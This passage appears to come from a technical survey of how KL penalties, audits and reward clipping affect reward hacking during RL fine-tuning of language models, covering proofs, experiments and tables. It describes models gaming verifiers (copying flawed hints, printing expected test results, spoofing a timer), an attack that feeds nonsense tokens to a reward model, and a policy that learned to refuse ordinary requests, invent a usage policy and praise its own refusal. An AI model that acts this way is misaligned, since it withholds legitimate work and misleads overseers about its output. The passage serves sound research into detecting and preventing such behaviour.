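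RePULSe trains a second model to find low-reward outputs, then lowers the first model's probability of producing them. Its first test used DistilGPT2, a small language model, with a single prompt and outputs of at most two tokens, so the total probability of offensive words could be calculated exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first, then barely reduced it further. RePULSe made it much lower at almost the same average reward.

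With the two larger models and a KL penalty, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off at low probabilities of bad outputs, although it made half as many updates to the main model. The advantage depended on training close to convergence. With weaker penalties, convergence took longer, and RePULSe did much worse than standard methods that trained for twice as many passes through the data.

RePULSe finds violations by their low reward, so it can help only with those that the reward model already scores low. An invented study that reviewers admire would score well, so the second model would not be steered toward it.

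### Why verifier feedback cannot single out the hacks

The main theoretical result on violations that score well comes from Moya and colleagues. They use a swap argument to prove that no method can guarantee *selective control*, which means making hacks less likely without making correct responses less likely, if the training record is its only information about which accepted responses are correct. That record includes the prompts, the responses, the verifier's decisions, and the policy's probabilities and gradients.

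1. Choose a labeling of the accepted responses under which the starting policy produces both correct responses and hacks.
2. Swap the labels, so that every correct response becomes a hack and every hack becomes correct. The verifier accepts exactly the same responses as before, so both labelings fit everything it reports.
3. Run the same training procedure under each labeling, with the same random choices. The rewards are identical, so the updates are identical, and the two runs produce the same sequence of policies.
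4. Under the original labeling, selective control requires the first group of hacks to become less likely while the other accepted responses do not. Under the swapped labeling, it requires the reverse. A single sequence of policies cannot do both.

The result covers a KL penalty because the penalty depends only on the policy and the reference, even though it limits total drift. The result also covers penalties on the size of the reward gradient and on changes in the relative odds of two accepted responses. The first half of the argument also applies to monitoring, because the training record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. No analysis of the record alone can therefore reliably show that hacks exist.

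Staying close to the reference can increase errors. Suppose a verifier accepts both of two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and the reference gives the right one 60 percent of the time. If the current policy gives the right one 90 percent of the time, a KL penalty pulls it back toward 60 percent, and the reward doesn't counteract this because it is the same for both answers.

Moya and colleagues illustrate the swap in a simulated problem with equal numbers of correct, hacked and rejected responses, where changing the strength of a penalty on the reward gradient changed which labeling benefited. Under one labeling, control was selective less than a quarter of the time with the strongest penalty, and never with no penalty or either of two weaker ones. With the labels swapped, control was selective the whole time without a penalty and never at the two strongest settings.

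The result rules out a guarantee across all labelings, but a method may still work on a particular task. People often know enough to reject the swapped labeling. For example, anyone who reads a program that just prints the expected test results can tell that it doesn't solve the problem. The proof also keeps the reference the same under both labelings, as if it held no evidence about correctness. A reference that learned from careful demonstrators does hold such evidence, since they would rarely have produced the hacks. The KL penalty can preserve the demonstrators' odds of producing a correct solution rather than a hack, but at the optimum it doesn't improve them.

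### What audits add

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose checking whether some accepted responses are actually correct. Their method, *projected audit correction*, uses these audits to estimate which direction of change in the model's parameters would make hacks more likely. It then removes the part of that direction that would also change the overall acceptance rate, and moves the parameters the opposite way along what remains. To first order, acceptance keeps growing at the same rate. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so any probability that the correction takes from hacks goes to correct responses.

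The guarantee is local and holds only if the audits cover the hacks well enough to give the right direction and the correction is stronger than the pressure from the verifier's reward. It also assumes exact gradients and correct audit labels.

The researchers tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt also contained a hint with a correct last pair and at least one error in the other digits, so copying it was a hack. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with five random seeds and no KL penalty.

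| Model | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The last row required 72 audits per run on average, compared with about 293 for full auditing. The audits were random, so any accepted response could be audited. In simulations with a fixed set of audited responses, hacks stayed common when the set was small. Removing the projection made little difference to the language model's final result (98.4 percent correct with full auditing) but slowed its improvement. After five rounds, correctness was 65.6 percent without the projection and 85.0 percent with it.

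Before reinforcement learning, 56 percent of accepted responses were hacks. The filter property suggests that if this share were the same for every prompt, the optimum under a KL penalty would preserve it, and about 44 percent of responses would be correct if all were accepted. That is much better than 2.2 percent but much worse than 97.2 percent. The experiment doesn't test this estimate because none of the runs used the penalty.

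The task was also unusually easy to audit, because a program could check every digit. An audit of an assistant that must not mislead its reviewers would have to establish whether an answer leaves a false impression. If an answer cited an invented study, careful auditors could settle the question by looking the study up. They would disagree most about the borderline answers, and the guarantee doesn't cover systematic errors in the labels.

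### A reference that already keeps its distance

The best reply to these arguments is that developers can choose the reference. If they first train it to stay well away from prohibited behavior, borderline outputs become rare under the reference, so the penalty discourages them too. The penalty still measures only distance from the reference, but the reference now reflects the prohibition, and the fine-tuned policy keeps a similar distance from prohibited behavior.

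The reply works well at moderate settings. The table below compares the original reference with two cleaner ones, using the same rewards as before.

| Reference probabilities (borderline, flagrant) | Borderline, β = 0.1 | Flagrant, β = 0.1 | Borderline, β = 0.05 | Flagrant, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³, 10⁻⁹ | 12.9% | 0.002% | 93.7% | 2.1% |
| 10⁻⁶, 10⁻¹² | 0.015% | 0.000002% | 2.2% | 0.05% |
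| 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁹ | 0.015% | 0.002% | 1.5% | 32.2% |

Making both kinds of violation a thousand times rarer in the reference policy keeps borderline answers below one in 6,000 at β = 0.1, which most developers would count as a margin. The last row shows that making only borderline answers rarer can increase flagrant ones. At β = 0.05, flagrant answers reach 32 percent instead of 2 percent, because the probability that the reward shifts away from honest answers no longer goes to borderline ones.

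The margin inherited from the reference shrinks quickly as β falls. With the original reference, borderline answers become as common as honest ones at β = 0.072. Making borderline answers a thousand times rarer in the reference only lowers that threshold to 0.036. Halving β squares the factor by which the reward multiplies an answer's odds, so the reference's odds for borderline answers must also be squared to keep borderline and honest answers equally common.

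Replacing the reference during training uses up the margin in the same way. He et al. periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy so that the penalty doesn't slow learning. If developers did this at β = 0.1, starting from the reference in the second row and training to the optimum each round, 2.2 percent of answers would be borderline after two rounds, and 71 percent would be flagrant after three.

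Such a reference is also difficult to build and to verify. The sampling problem that Zhao and colleagues describe applies to safety training too: when a borderline output appears only once in 100,000 samples, ordinary training rarely samples it and has little chance to make it rarer. To show with 95 percent confidence that borderline outputs occur less than once in a million samples, developers would need about three million samples with none. Someone would have to judge those samples against a rule whose application to borderline cases is unclear by definition.

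Safety training also covers only the borderline outputs that people thought to include. A reference model trained not to flatter reviewers may still bury an unfavorable result in a subordinate clause, which would then become the nearest unblocked strategy. Training the reference to avoid all borderline outputs would also make legitimate answers of that kind rare. A frank account of a disputed study may resemble a misleading one closely enough for safety training to suppress both, and the KL penalty would then discourage the fine-tuned model equally from producing either.

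## Whether reward errors are heavy-tailed in practice

The heavy-tail theorem applies only if the reward is heavy-tailed over the reference policy's outputs. Researchers can partly check this by measuring the reward. They cannot observe the error X directly, so they infer what they can about it from those measurements.

A very heavy tail is easy to recognize. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) compares 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with 10,000 from a Lomax distribution, whose tail follows a power law. The normal draws span less than 10 units, while the largest Lomax draws are around 400. A less heavy tail is harder to distinguish from a light one, and researchers usually rely on two tools to do it.

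A *Q-Q plot* sets the sorted values of a sample against the values expected from a reference distribution, such as the normal. The points form a straight line if the two distributions have the same shape. The exponential is the most useful reference here because it marks the border between light and heavy tails. If the curve keeps getting steeper at the high end, the sample's tail is heavy, and if it bends downward, the tail is light.

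The *Hill estimator* averages the logarithms of the ratios of the k largest values to the (k+1)th largest. If the probability of exceeding t falls like t⁻ᵃ, the estimate approaches 1/a, so the t⁻³ tail would give about 0.33. Researchers compute it for many values of k and look for a range where it stays level. However, adding a constant to every score changes the estimate but not the tilted policy. The estimator is also designed for power laws, so it can miss a thinner heavy tail such as exp(−√t).

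### Samples of random and ordinary text

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues made the first measurements aimed at this question. They tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, then used Starling to score 16,000 sequences that Llama 7B-chat had written, each up to 133 tokens long.

The Pythia model's scores for random tokens were approximately normal. Starling's had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the exponential plot was consistent with either a light or a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 at the highest values, which would correspond to a t⁻⁵ tail, but it fluctuated elsewhere. On the text from Llama, Starling's scores looked light-tailed because the exponential plot bent downward and the Hill estimate never stabilized.

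Kwa and colleagues give the Llama result more weight because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens. But that result covers only one reward model and one policy, and a sample of 16,000 provides little information about very rare outputs. If one output in 100,000 had an enormous score, a sample of that size would contain no such output 85 percent of the time.

### Searching for extreme scores

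To look further into the tail, Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which changes tokens step by step to raise the score. The best sequence scored 2.2377, but its log probability under Llama was −1,339.70, or about −10 per token.

If a policy produced this sequence 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved like the reference, its KL divergence would be 0.01·(ln 0.01 + 1,339.70), or 13.35 nats. Kwa and colleagues give the gain in average reward as 0.01·(2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but that product is 0.019. Getting 0.02571 requires a plus sign instead of the minus, which would be correct if the reference's average reward were −0.3329.

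The gain is tiny in either case, and would outweigh the KL penalty only if β were below about 0.0014, or 0.0019 with the larger figure. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.03 and 0.1. Kwa and colleagues note that a policy could gain far more reward at the same divergence by favoring the reference policy's own high-scoring outputs. But they did not search every possible sequence, so they can't rule out a more probable one with a much higher score.

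### Newer reward models

Later measurements also mostly show that scores are light-tailed on ordinary text. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on partial solutions to competition mathematics problems. The full distributions were skewed and often had several peaks, but the top 20 percent of scores closely fit a normal tail in all nine additional cases it tested. This is useful evidence about moderately high scores, but much weaker evidence about extreme ones, such as the top millionth.

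*BEACON* (2025) describes scores from a Nemotron reward model as roughly normal, with occasional low outliers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that scores for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts are not normal, with the longer tail again on the low side. Low outliers do little harm here, because training moves probability away from responses with low scores.

The skew reverses when the outputs are not ordinary text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scores every possible one-token answer to a single question and finds a longer high tail for every reward model tested. Starling's scores likewise had a longer high tail on random tokens but a longer low tail on text from Llama. Skew doesn't establish that a tail is heavy, but the pattern suggests that samples of ordinary text may be a poor guide to the rewards a policy can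 reach once it moves away from such text.

Zhang and colleagues give more direct evidence of this. They say that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, but they found inflated upper tails when they trained a policy, Qwen3-1.7B, to attack the same Skywork model whose top scores had looked normal on mathematics. The attack, called TOMPA, passes the policy's token IDs directly to a reward model with a different vocabulary, and nonsense can earn high scores. Under a KL penalty, the average of exp(a·r) grew faster with a than it would for a standard normal distribution.

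This result doesn't establish that reward errors are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, as the theorem requires. An exponential tail or a small cluster of high scores could produce the same growth, and the scores came from a policy in training, not the reference. The result does show that light tails on ordinary text don't guarantee that a reward model will withstand a policy that learns to exploit it.

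### Why a light-tailed reward does not settle the matter

Kwa and colleagues regard a light-tailed reward as a strong sign that the error is light-tailed too. They acknowledge that the true utility V and the error X could both be heavy-tailed and cancel each other out, but consider this unusual. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, take this possibility more seriously. They suggest that a measure may have no long upper tail even though both the goal and the error do, in which case the upper tail of the error is essentially the lower tail of the goal.

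Suppose an answer that cites an invented study leads to a medical disaster, so V = −1,000, but the reviewer gives it an ordinary score of 1. The error is 1,001, yet a plot of the scores would look ordinary no matter how many such answers the sample contained. This possibility matters most for prohibitions on rare but extremely harmful acts.

Utility V and error X may depend on each other even when both are light-tailed. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so errors are large only near average utility. Kwa and colleagues state that selecting outputs with ever higher rewards brings average utility back to 0, its level without selection.

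Average utility actually approaches 1 as the threshold rises. Among outputs with large errors, those with higher utility need smaller errors to pass a high threshold, and this advantage grows with the threshold. Average utility is about 0.57 at a threshold of 10 and 0.96 at a threshold of 100. If the error had variance 4 at every level of utility, the averages would be about 2.1 and 20. The counterexample still works, since average utility can't rise above 1 however strong the selection is, but it doesn't show that further optimization reverses earlier gains in utility.

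A different pattern of light-tailed errors does produce that result. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study a system that generates N answers and picks the one with the highest score. They assume that the scores of correct and incorrect answers are both normally distributed. If correct answers have the higher average score but incorrect ones vary more, generating a few answers helps, but with enough answers the system almost always picks an incorrect one, because the highest scores in a large sample come from the group that varies more.

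The same calculation works for the tilted policy. Write μ and σ for the average and standard deviation of each group's scores. Tilting multiplies the odds of an incorrect answer against a correct one by

exp((μ_incorrect − μ_correct)/β + (σ²_incorrect − σ²_correct)/(2β²)).

As β falls, the variance term grows faster than the average term. In the table below, half of the reference policy's answers are correct. Correct answers have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2.

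| Policy | Average proxy reward | Incorrect answers | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 1.8 | 31% | 0.6 nats |
| Tilted, β = 0.44 | 3.3 | 24% | 3.0 nats |
| Tilted, β = 0.22 | 6.0 | 50% | 12.6 nats |
| Tilted, β = 0.15 | 9.5 | 96% | 32 nats |

The proxy reward rises throughout, while accuracy improves and then collapses. When accuracy starts to fall depends strongly on the spread of rewards among incorrect answers. If that spread had a standard deviation of 1.5, incorrect answers would again make up 50 percent of outputs by the time the KL divergence reached 2.1 nats.

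This kind of dependence can explain an apparent conflict in the evidence. Gao and colleagues found that strong optimization of small reward models eventually reduced true reward, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably not independent, because policies that seek high errors may also acquire features that people dislike. Alternatively, they say, a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or the OpenAI reward models that Gao and colleagues used might have had heavy-tailed errors.

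Results with bounded scores make dependence more plausible. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scaled scores to between 0 and 1 and used them to select from up to 1,024 answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy typically rose at first and then fell, even though neither the scores nor the errors could be heavy-tailed. Hsu and colleagues report "heavy" tails on some prompts, but they use the term for distributions with many scores near the maximum.

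Correlation between utility and error is not enough to produce such a reversal if the two are jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that the average utility of outputs above a high threshold t is then approximately

t·(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2·Cov(V, X)).

They assume that utility varies more than the error, so the fraction is positive and utility rises with the threshold. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. For example, if utility has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, average utility is about −0.25t, so raising the threshold lowers utility from the start. For utility to rise and then fall, the relationship between utility and error has to change across the range of outputs, as it does when incorrect answers have more variable scores.

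### Learned scores, verifiers and real-world returns

How much heavy-tailed errors matter depends on the type of reward. Pass/fail verifiers and partial-credit scores, such as the fraction of tests that a program passes, give bounded rewards. The heavy-tail theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, and the relevant limit on rare outputs is the exp(1/β) cap.

Some automatically computed rewards have no natural limit. For example, if developers reward a model for how many times faster its program runs than an existing one, a program that makes the timer falsely record almost no time could earn an enormous score. Learned reward models usually have no built-in limit either, but the available samples suggest that very high scores are rare on ordinary text.

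Real-world returns, such as a trading agent's profits, are more likely to be heavy-tailed. A recommendation system optimized for engagement, such as clicks or viewing time, changes what its users want, and their changed preferences affect what it recommends next. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that this feedback can produce errors with power-law tails.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang ran a simple simulation of a user whose preferences drift toward content the user has already seen. The measure used to choose among recommendation algorithms underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measure and the goal correlated at 0.8. The setting with the highest measured value, 61,099, had a true value of only 986, while the best available true value was 56,539. The errors looked heavy-tailed, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

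They also derive a rough rule for a bounded goal with an independent power-law error. If the measure's overall correlation with the goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Keeping a fraction f of outputs produces a KL divergence of ln(1/f), so this threshold can be compared with a KL budget.

| Correlation with the goal | Smallest safe fraction | KL divergence |
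|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 49% | 0.7 nats |
| 0.99 | 14% | 2.0 nats |
| 0.99995 | 1% | 4.6 nats |

Under these assumptions, a proxy that looks excellent in ordinary tests could become misleading at a KL divergence of only 2 nats. With normal errors, the proxy's correlation with true reward among the highest-scoring outputs declines much more slowly.

Heavy tails are most dangerous when they depend on utility. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of utility, but its tail is heavier for worse outputs. As selection gets stronger, average utility falls without limit, and checking only the error's average and variance would not reveal the problem.

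Heavier tails do not always do more harm, though. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, larger errors tend to occur at lower utility, and average utility falls toward its minimum faster when the error's power-law tail is lighter. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing which outputs are in the tail as well as how heavy it is.

### What clipping costs

Developers can remove a heavy upper tail by clipping, which replaces every reward outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. But the range has to be narrow for the penalty to keep rare outputs rare. If the reference policy produces a violation once in a million outputs, a range of 1 requires a β of at least 0.11 to keep the fine-tuned policy's rate below 1 percent in the worst case. At β = 0.1, the range can be at most 0.92, which is less than one standard deviation on the scale that Ziegler and colleagues used. Clipping at ten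 standard deviations would remove absurd scores but leave the range too wide to guarantee a rate below 1 percent.

How much information clipping loses depends on what the reward represents. Developers usually fit reward models so that the difference between two scores gives the log odds that a person prefers one output to the other. A difference of 10 corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1, which ordinary preference data can hardly support, so clipping such differences may lose little information.

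Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping does more damage when the reward is profit. Suppose a trading strategy earns 1 on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses 10,000 on the other. Its average daily return is about −9. If developers clip each day's reward to between −10 and 10, the average becomes about 0.99, and the strategy looks better than one that earns 0.5 every day. Clipping introduces a large error into a reward that had none, and the error favors the strategy with rare but very large losses.

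### What measurement would settle the question

No finite sample can prove that a tail is heavy or light in the mathematical sense, and real reward models have a maximum score. A more useful test is whether any outputs score high enough to offset their rarity at the KL coefficient β developers intend to use. Outputs with probability q under the reference policy π₀ need a reward advantage of about β·ln(1/q), so an adversarial search should maximize r(y) + β·ln π₀(y) instead of the reward alone. The search by Kwa and colleagues favored high scores regardless of probability, which helps explain why it found such improbable text. Even a search that accounts for probability could miss a large family of similar outputs that are individually rare but common in total.

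Developers can estimate how often the reference policy would exceed a given score, even if it would do so only once in a billion samples. They can sample from a policy trained to score highly and weight each output by π₀(y)/π(y), its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the trained policy. The estimate is unreliable if a few samples carry most of the weight, or if the trained policy rarely or never produces some kinds of high-scoring output. Developers would also need to repeat the test for different types of prompt, since an average can hide a severe problem on a few prompts.

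These tests measure the reward, so developers also need evidence about true utility. They could have careful reviewers judge samples at each score level, then check whether quality keeps rising among the highest scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes calibration in the tail as a signal of reward hacking when a system selects the best of N outputs. In one of its models, the errors for good and bad outputs follow the same normal distribution, and the quality of the selected output approaches the maximum as N grows. If reviewers found that quality fell at the highest scores, this would indicate overoptimization whether or not the tail was heavy.

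The reviewers would also have to examine outputs with ordinary scores, because a disastrous answer might have gone unnoticed among them. They would again need about three million reviews to rule out a one-in-a-million disaster with 95 percent confidence.

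## What changing the penalty does in trained models

A larger β could improve a training run by slowing the policy down, so that a run of a given length ends before much overoptimization, the stage at which proxy reward still rises while true utility falls. Developers could get that benefit without a penalty by stopping earlier. A larger β could also lead the policy to better outputs than an unpenalized run ever reaches, and only this effect would show that the penalty steers training away from bad behavior. To detect it, researchers have to compare runs either at equal KL divergence or at each run's best stopping point.

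### Two early results

In a 2019 experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug reversed the sign of the learned reward while the KL penalty kept pulling the model toward natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The penalty kept the text fluent, which was its original purpose, but did not keep the content acceptable. If the run used the same 10-nat target as the team's other sentiment runs, the penalty allowed the model to always produce a kind of text that the reference produced only once in 22,000 samples. A model trained on web text probably writes explicit passages more often than that.

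Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested the penalty in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and then trained policies on the proxies. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score closely followed d·(a − b·ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy. By this formula, the gain peaks and then falls to zero when the divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

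Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but didn't measurably raise the gold score. The penalized runs followed the same gold-score curve as the unpenalized runs and converged sooner, so they compared the penalty to early stopping. They cautioned that the result might depend heavily on their training settings.

### Judges that a policy learns to fool

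*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with language models as judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict its scores, some directly and some after writing out their reasoning. Every policy trained with a direct judge eventually hacked the reward. Its score from that judge approached the maximum while its score from the gold judge fell. With larger training judges, the gold judge's score peaked higher and started falling later.

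The researchers then varied the KL penalty for one pairing, a Llama-3.1-8B policy and the 14-billion-parameter direct judge. They tried weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and reported similar reward hacking at every weight. In the appendix, they also write that policies reached high scores from the training judge when the weight was "larger than 0.01". This may be an error for "smaller", since a heavier penalty should make high scores harder to reach. It is therefore unclear how much the two heaviest penalties slowed the policy.

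These weights were too small to guarantee a margin. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and divides the differences in their scores by the group's standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.5 points, a weight of 0.1 amounts to a penalty of about 0.05 points per nat. With scores from 0 to 9, keeping an output that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy below 1 percent in the worst case would take nearly 1 point per nat, about 20 times as much. The penalty per nat also shrinks during training if the policy converges on one kind of answer, because the scores in each group then vary less. The sweep is good evidence that penalties of ordinary size fail against a weak judge, but it doesn't test one strong enough to guarantee a margin.

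A policy trained without any penalty, against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring, learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and append a note praising its own refusal. This strategy is much like the invented study in the example of the assistant and its reviewers. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them did this. The gold judge scored such answers highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. The policy also scored 89.6 percent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge.

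The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, so a shorter run would have shown little sign of the later increase. A KL penalty ought to work best against outputs very unlike the reference policy's usual answers, such as a fabricated policy document, but no run combined a KL penalty with a reasoning judge, so the experiment did not test this.

### Runs in which the penalty helped

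*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann and colleagues, provides the clearest cases in favor of the KL penalty, although they aim to replace it with gradient regularization, which penalizes the size of the reward's gradient. This favors regions where small changes to the policy hardly change the reward, and they argue that reward models are more accurate there.

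The table gives results for Qwen2.5 models. The first row shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4.1 Nano chose over a reference answer, and the other rows show the percentage of grade-school math problems solved.

| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Rule-based check, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
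| Rule-based check, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language-model judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language-model judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

In the last row, the unpenalized model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems, while the penalized one improved by 18 points. The judge was a small model that saw the correct answer but still rewarded excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. However, the comparison was made at the end of training, and the smaller model's accuracy peaked early, before the hack became dominant, so early stopping might have preserved some of the accuracy that the penalty preserved. The results for the larger models also don't include variation between runs. For the smaller model, the penalty's 3.5-point advantage is no larger than the standard deviation across three unpenalized runs with different seeds.

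The first row is better evidence that the penalty does more than slow training. Ackermann and colleagues stopped each of those runs according to its win rate during training, and the penalized model still finished 8.6 points ahead. The penalty also helped at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, by 4.1 and 5.9 points. These results conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding, at least for these models and with a penalty weight chosen by search.

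The exp(R/β) cap can't explain the success with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Judge and formatting scores together ranged over about 5 points and β was 0.05, so the cap allowed growth by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. More plausibly, the brackets and tags changed the text throughout the answer, and the penalty applied to each unusual token. A fabricated citation in otherwise ordinary prose would incur a much smaller penalty.

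With a rule-based check, the penalty gave no benefit and lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. The comparison with gradient regularization may also be slightly unfair to the penalty. In the mathematics experiments, the researchers took β from their earlier work without tuning it and trained the penalized models at a lower learning rate than the gradient-regularized ones.

### What β developers use

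Recent recipes for training on rewards that a program can check mostly leave out the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and say that Kimi keeps the penalty for stable training. ByteDance's DAPO recipe (2025) also omits it, and DeepSeek's report on its R1 models (2025) gives a weight of 0.001 for R1-Zero. At that weight, making a one-in-a-million output certain would subtract only 0.014 points from a reward that ranges from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of their main experiments because it had not improved results.

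Developers use larger KL penalty weights (β) when the reward is a learned model. For summaries and instruction-following, Ackermann and colleagues searched values between 0.03 and 0.15. To guarantee that an output with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy stays below 1 percent after training, β must be at least 0.11 for each point of range in the reward scores. Even a β of 0.15 is therefore too small to guarantee this if scores span more than about 1.4 points.

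Without the penalty, most recipes still clip each update, which limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it ends up from the original model. GRPO stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the token is, say, 30 percent more likely than under the policy that generated the batch. But that comparison policy is also updated during training, so the increases can compound. If a probability grew by 30 percent per update, 53 updates would multiply it by a million.

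### Replacing the reference during training

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current policy. DeepSeek did this every 400 steps when training R1-Zero. If each round reaches the exact optimum, k rounds are equivalent to one round with a penalty coefficient of β/k, so the exp(1/β) cap for rewards between 0 and 1 becomes exp(k/β).

The next table tracks an output that the original model produces once in a million samples. This output gets a reward of 1, every other output gets 0, β is 0.3, and each round reaches its optimum.

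| Round | Share of outputs | KL from current reference (nats) | KL from original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.08% | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 38% | 0.81 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.72 | 12.8 |

The penalized divergence never exceeds about 0.8 nats, but by the end almost every output is one the original model hardly ever produced. A developer who resets the reference policy and wants a margin has to measure divergence from the original model separately.

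Measured quality nevertheless improved with resets. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a large reward model as the gold standard. It scored summaries from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model above the reference summaries 62.2 percent of the time with a fixed reference policy and 78.1 percent with resets. The gain was similar for Qwen2.5 at 0.5 billion parameters, about half as large for Pythia at 2.8 billion, and absent for Qwen2.5 at 1.5 billion.

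Resetting the reference policy gave a higher gold score than using a smaller β toward the original model, even though the two should have the same optimum. In one comparison, a run with β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps reached about the same proxy reward after 1,200 steps as a run with β = 0.06 and a fixed reference, but its gold score was significantly higher. Gradually lowering β with a fixed reference closed only part of the gap. The researchers think resets help because the gradient shrinks late in each round, after the reward has stopped rising, and the policy settles where the reward model is more accurate. The next round then starts from there.

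This result complicates the argument about a margin. Resets weaken the theory's only guarantee, yet they can reduce reward hacking in practice. The exact optimum is evidently a poor guide to where a finite run ends, so a weak guarantee doesn't imply bad behavior. Good average quality is also little evidence about the rarest outputs.

### Shared parameters can suppress a hack or spread it

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) examines one reason training departs from the tilted policy. At the optimum, outputs with equal reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, on every prompt. But real models use the same parameters for all prompts, so an update on one prompt changes the answers to others.

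Their test is small enough for them to compute every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answers 64 single-digit multiplication problems by choosing one of 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the verifier accepts the correct answer and one designated wrong answer. The researchers vary how many problems share the same wrong answer, from 1 to all 64, without changing the number of verifier errors. They measure the *hack fraction*, the share of accepted probability that belongs to the wrong answer, averaged over problems. At the exact optimum under a KL penalty, the hack fraction would equal its starting value of 0.128 at every β.

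Without a penalty, the hack fraction fell to 0.025, with 97.4 percent accuracy, when each wrong answer worked on a single problem. It rose to 0.160, with 84.0 percent accuracy, when one wrong answer worked on every problem.

Training on a problem that accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely there and, through shared parameters, on other problems too. Training on a problem that rejects the answer has the opposite effect, because GRPO and similar methods make answers with below-average rewards less likely. In a simplified version of the model, training on other problems makes the wrong answer more likely when the share of its probability that lies on problems accepting it exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. This share gives more weight to problems whose updates strongly affect each other. Since the pass rate rises during training, the wrong answer can spread early and decline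 later.

The researchers checked this explanation by giving each problem its own copy of the same transformer. With separate copies, the hack fraction no longer depended on how many problems shared a wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared one, the copies kept 95.9 percent accuracy and their hack fraction fell by 0.090.

The ten runs ended with an average hack fraction of 0.160, but individual runs ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, and the median of 0.11 was below the starting value. This setting alone therefore doesn't show that sharing amplifies the hack, but other settings do. The table gives the change in hack fraction from the start of training (Adam is a widely used optimizer, and SGD is plain gradient descent).

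| Training method | Wrong answer accepted on 1 problem | Accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, step size 0.001 | −0.104 | +0.028 |
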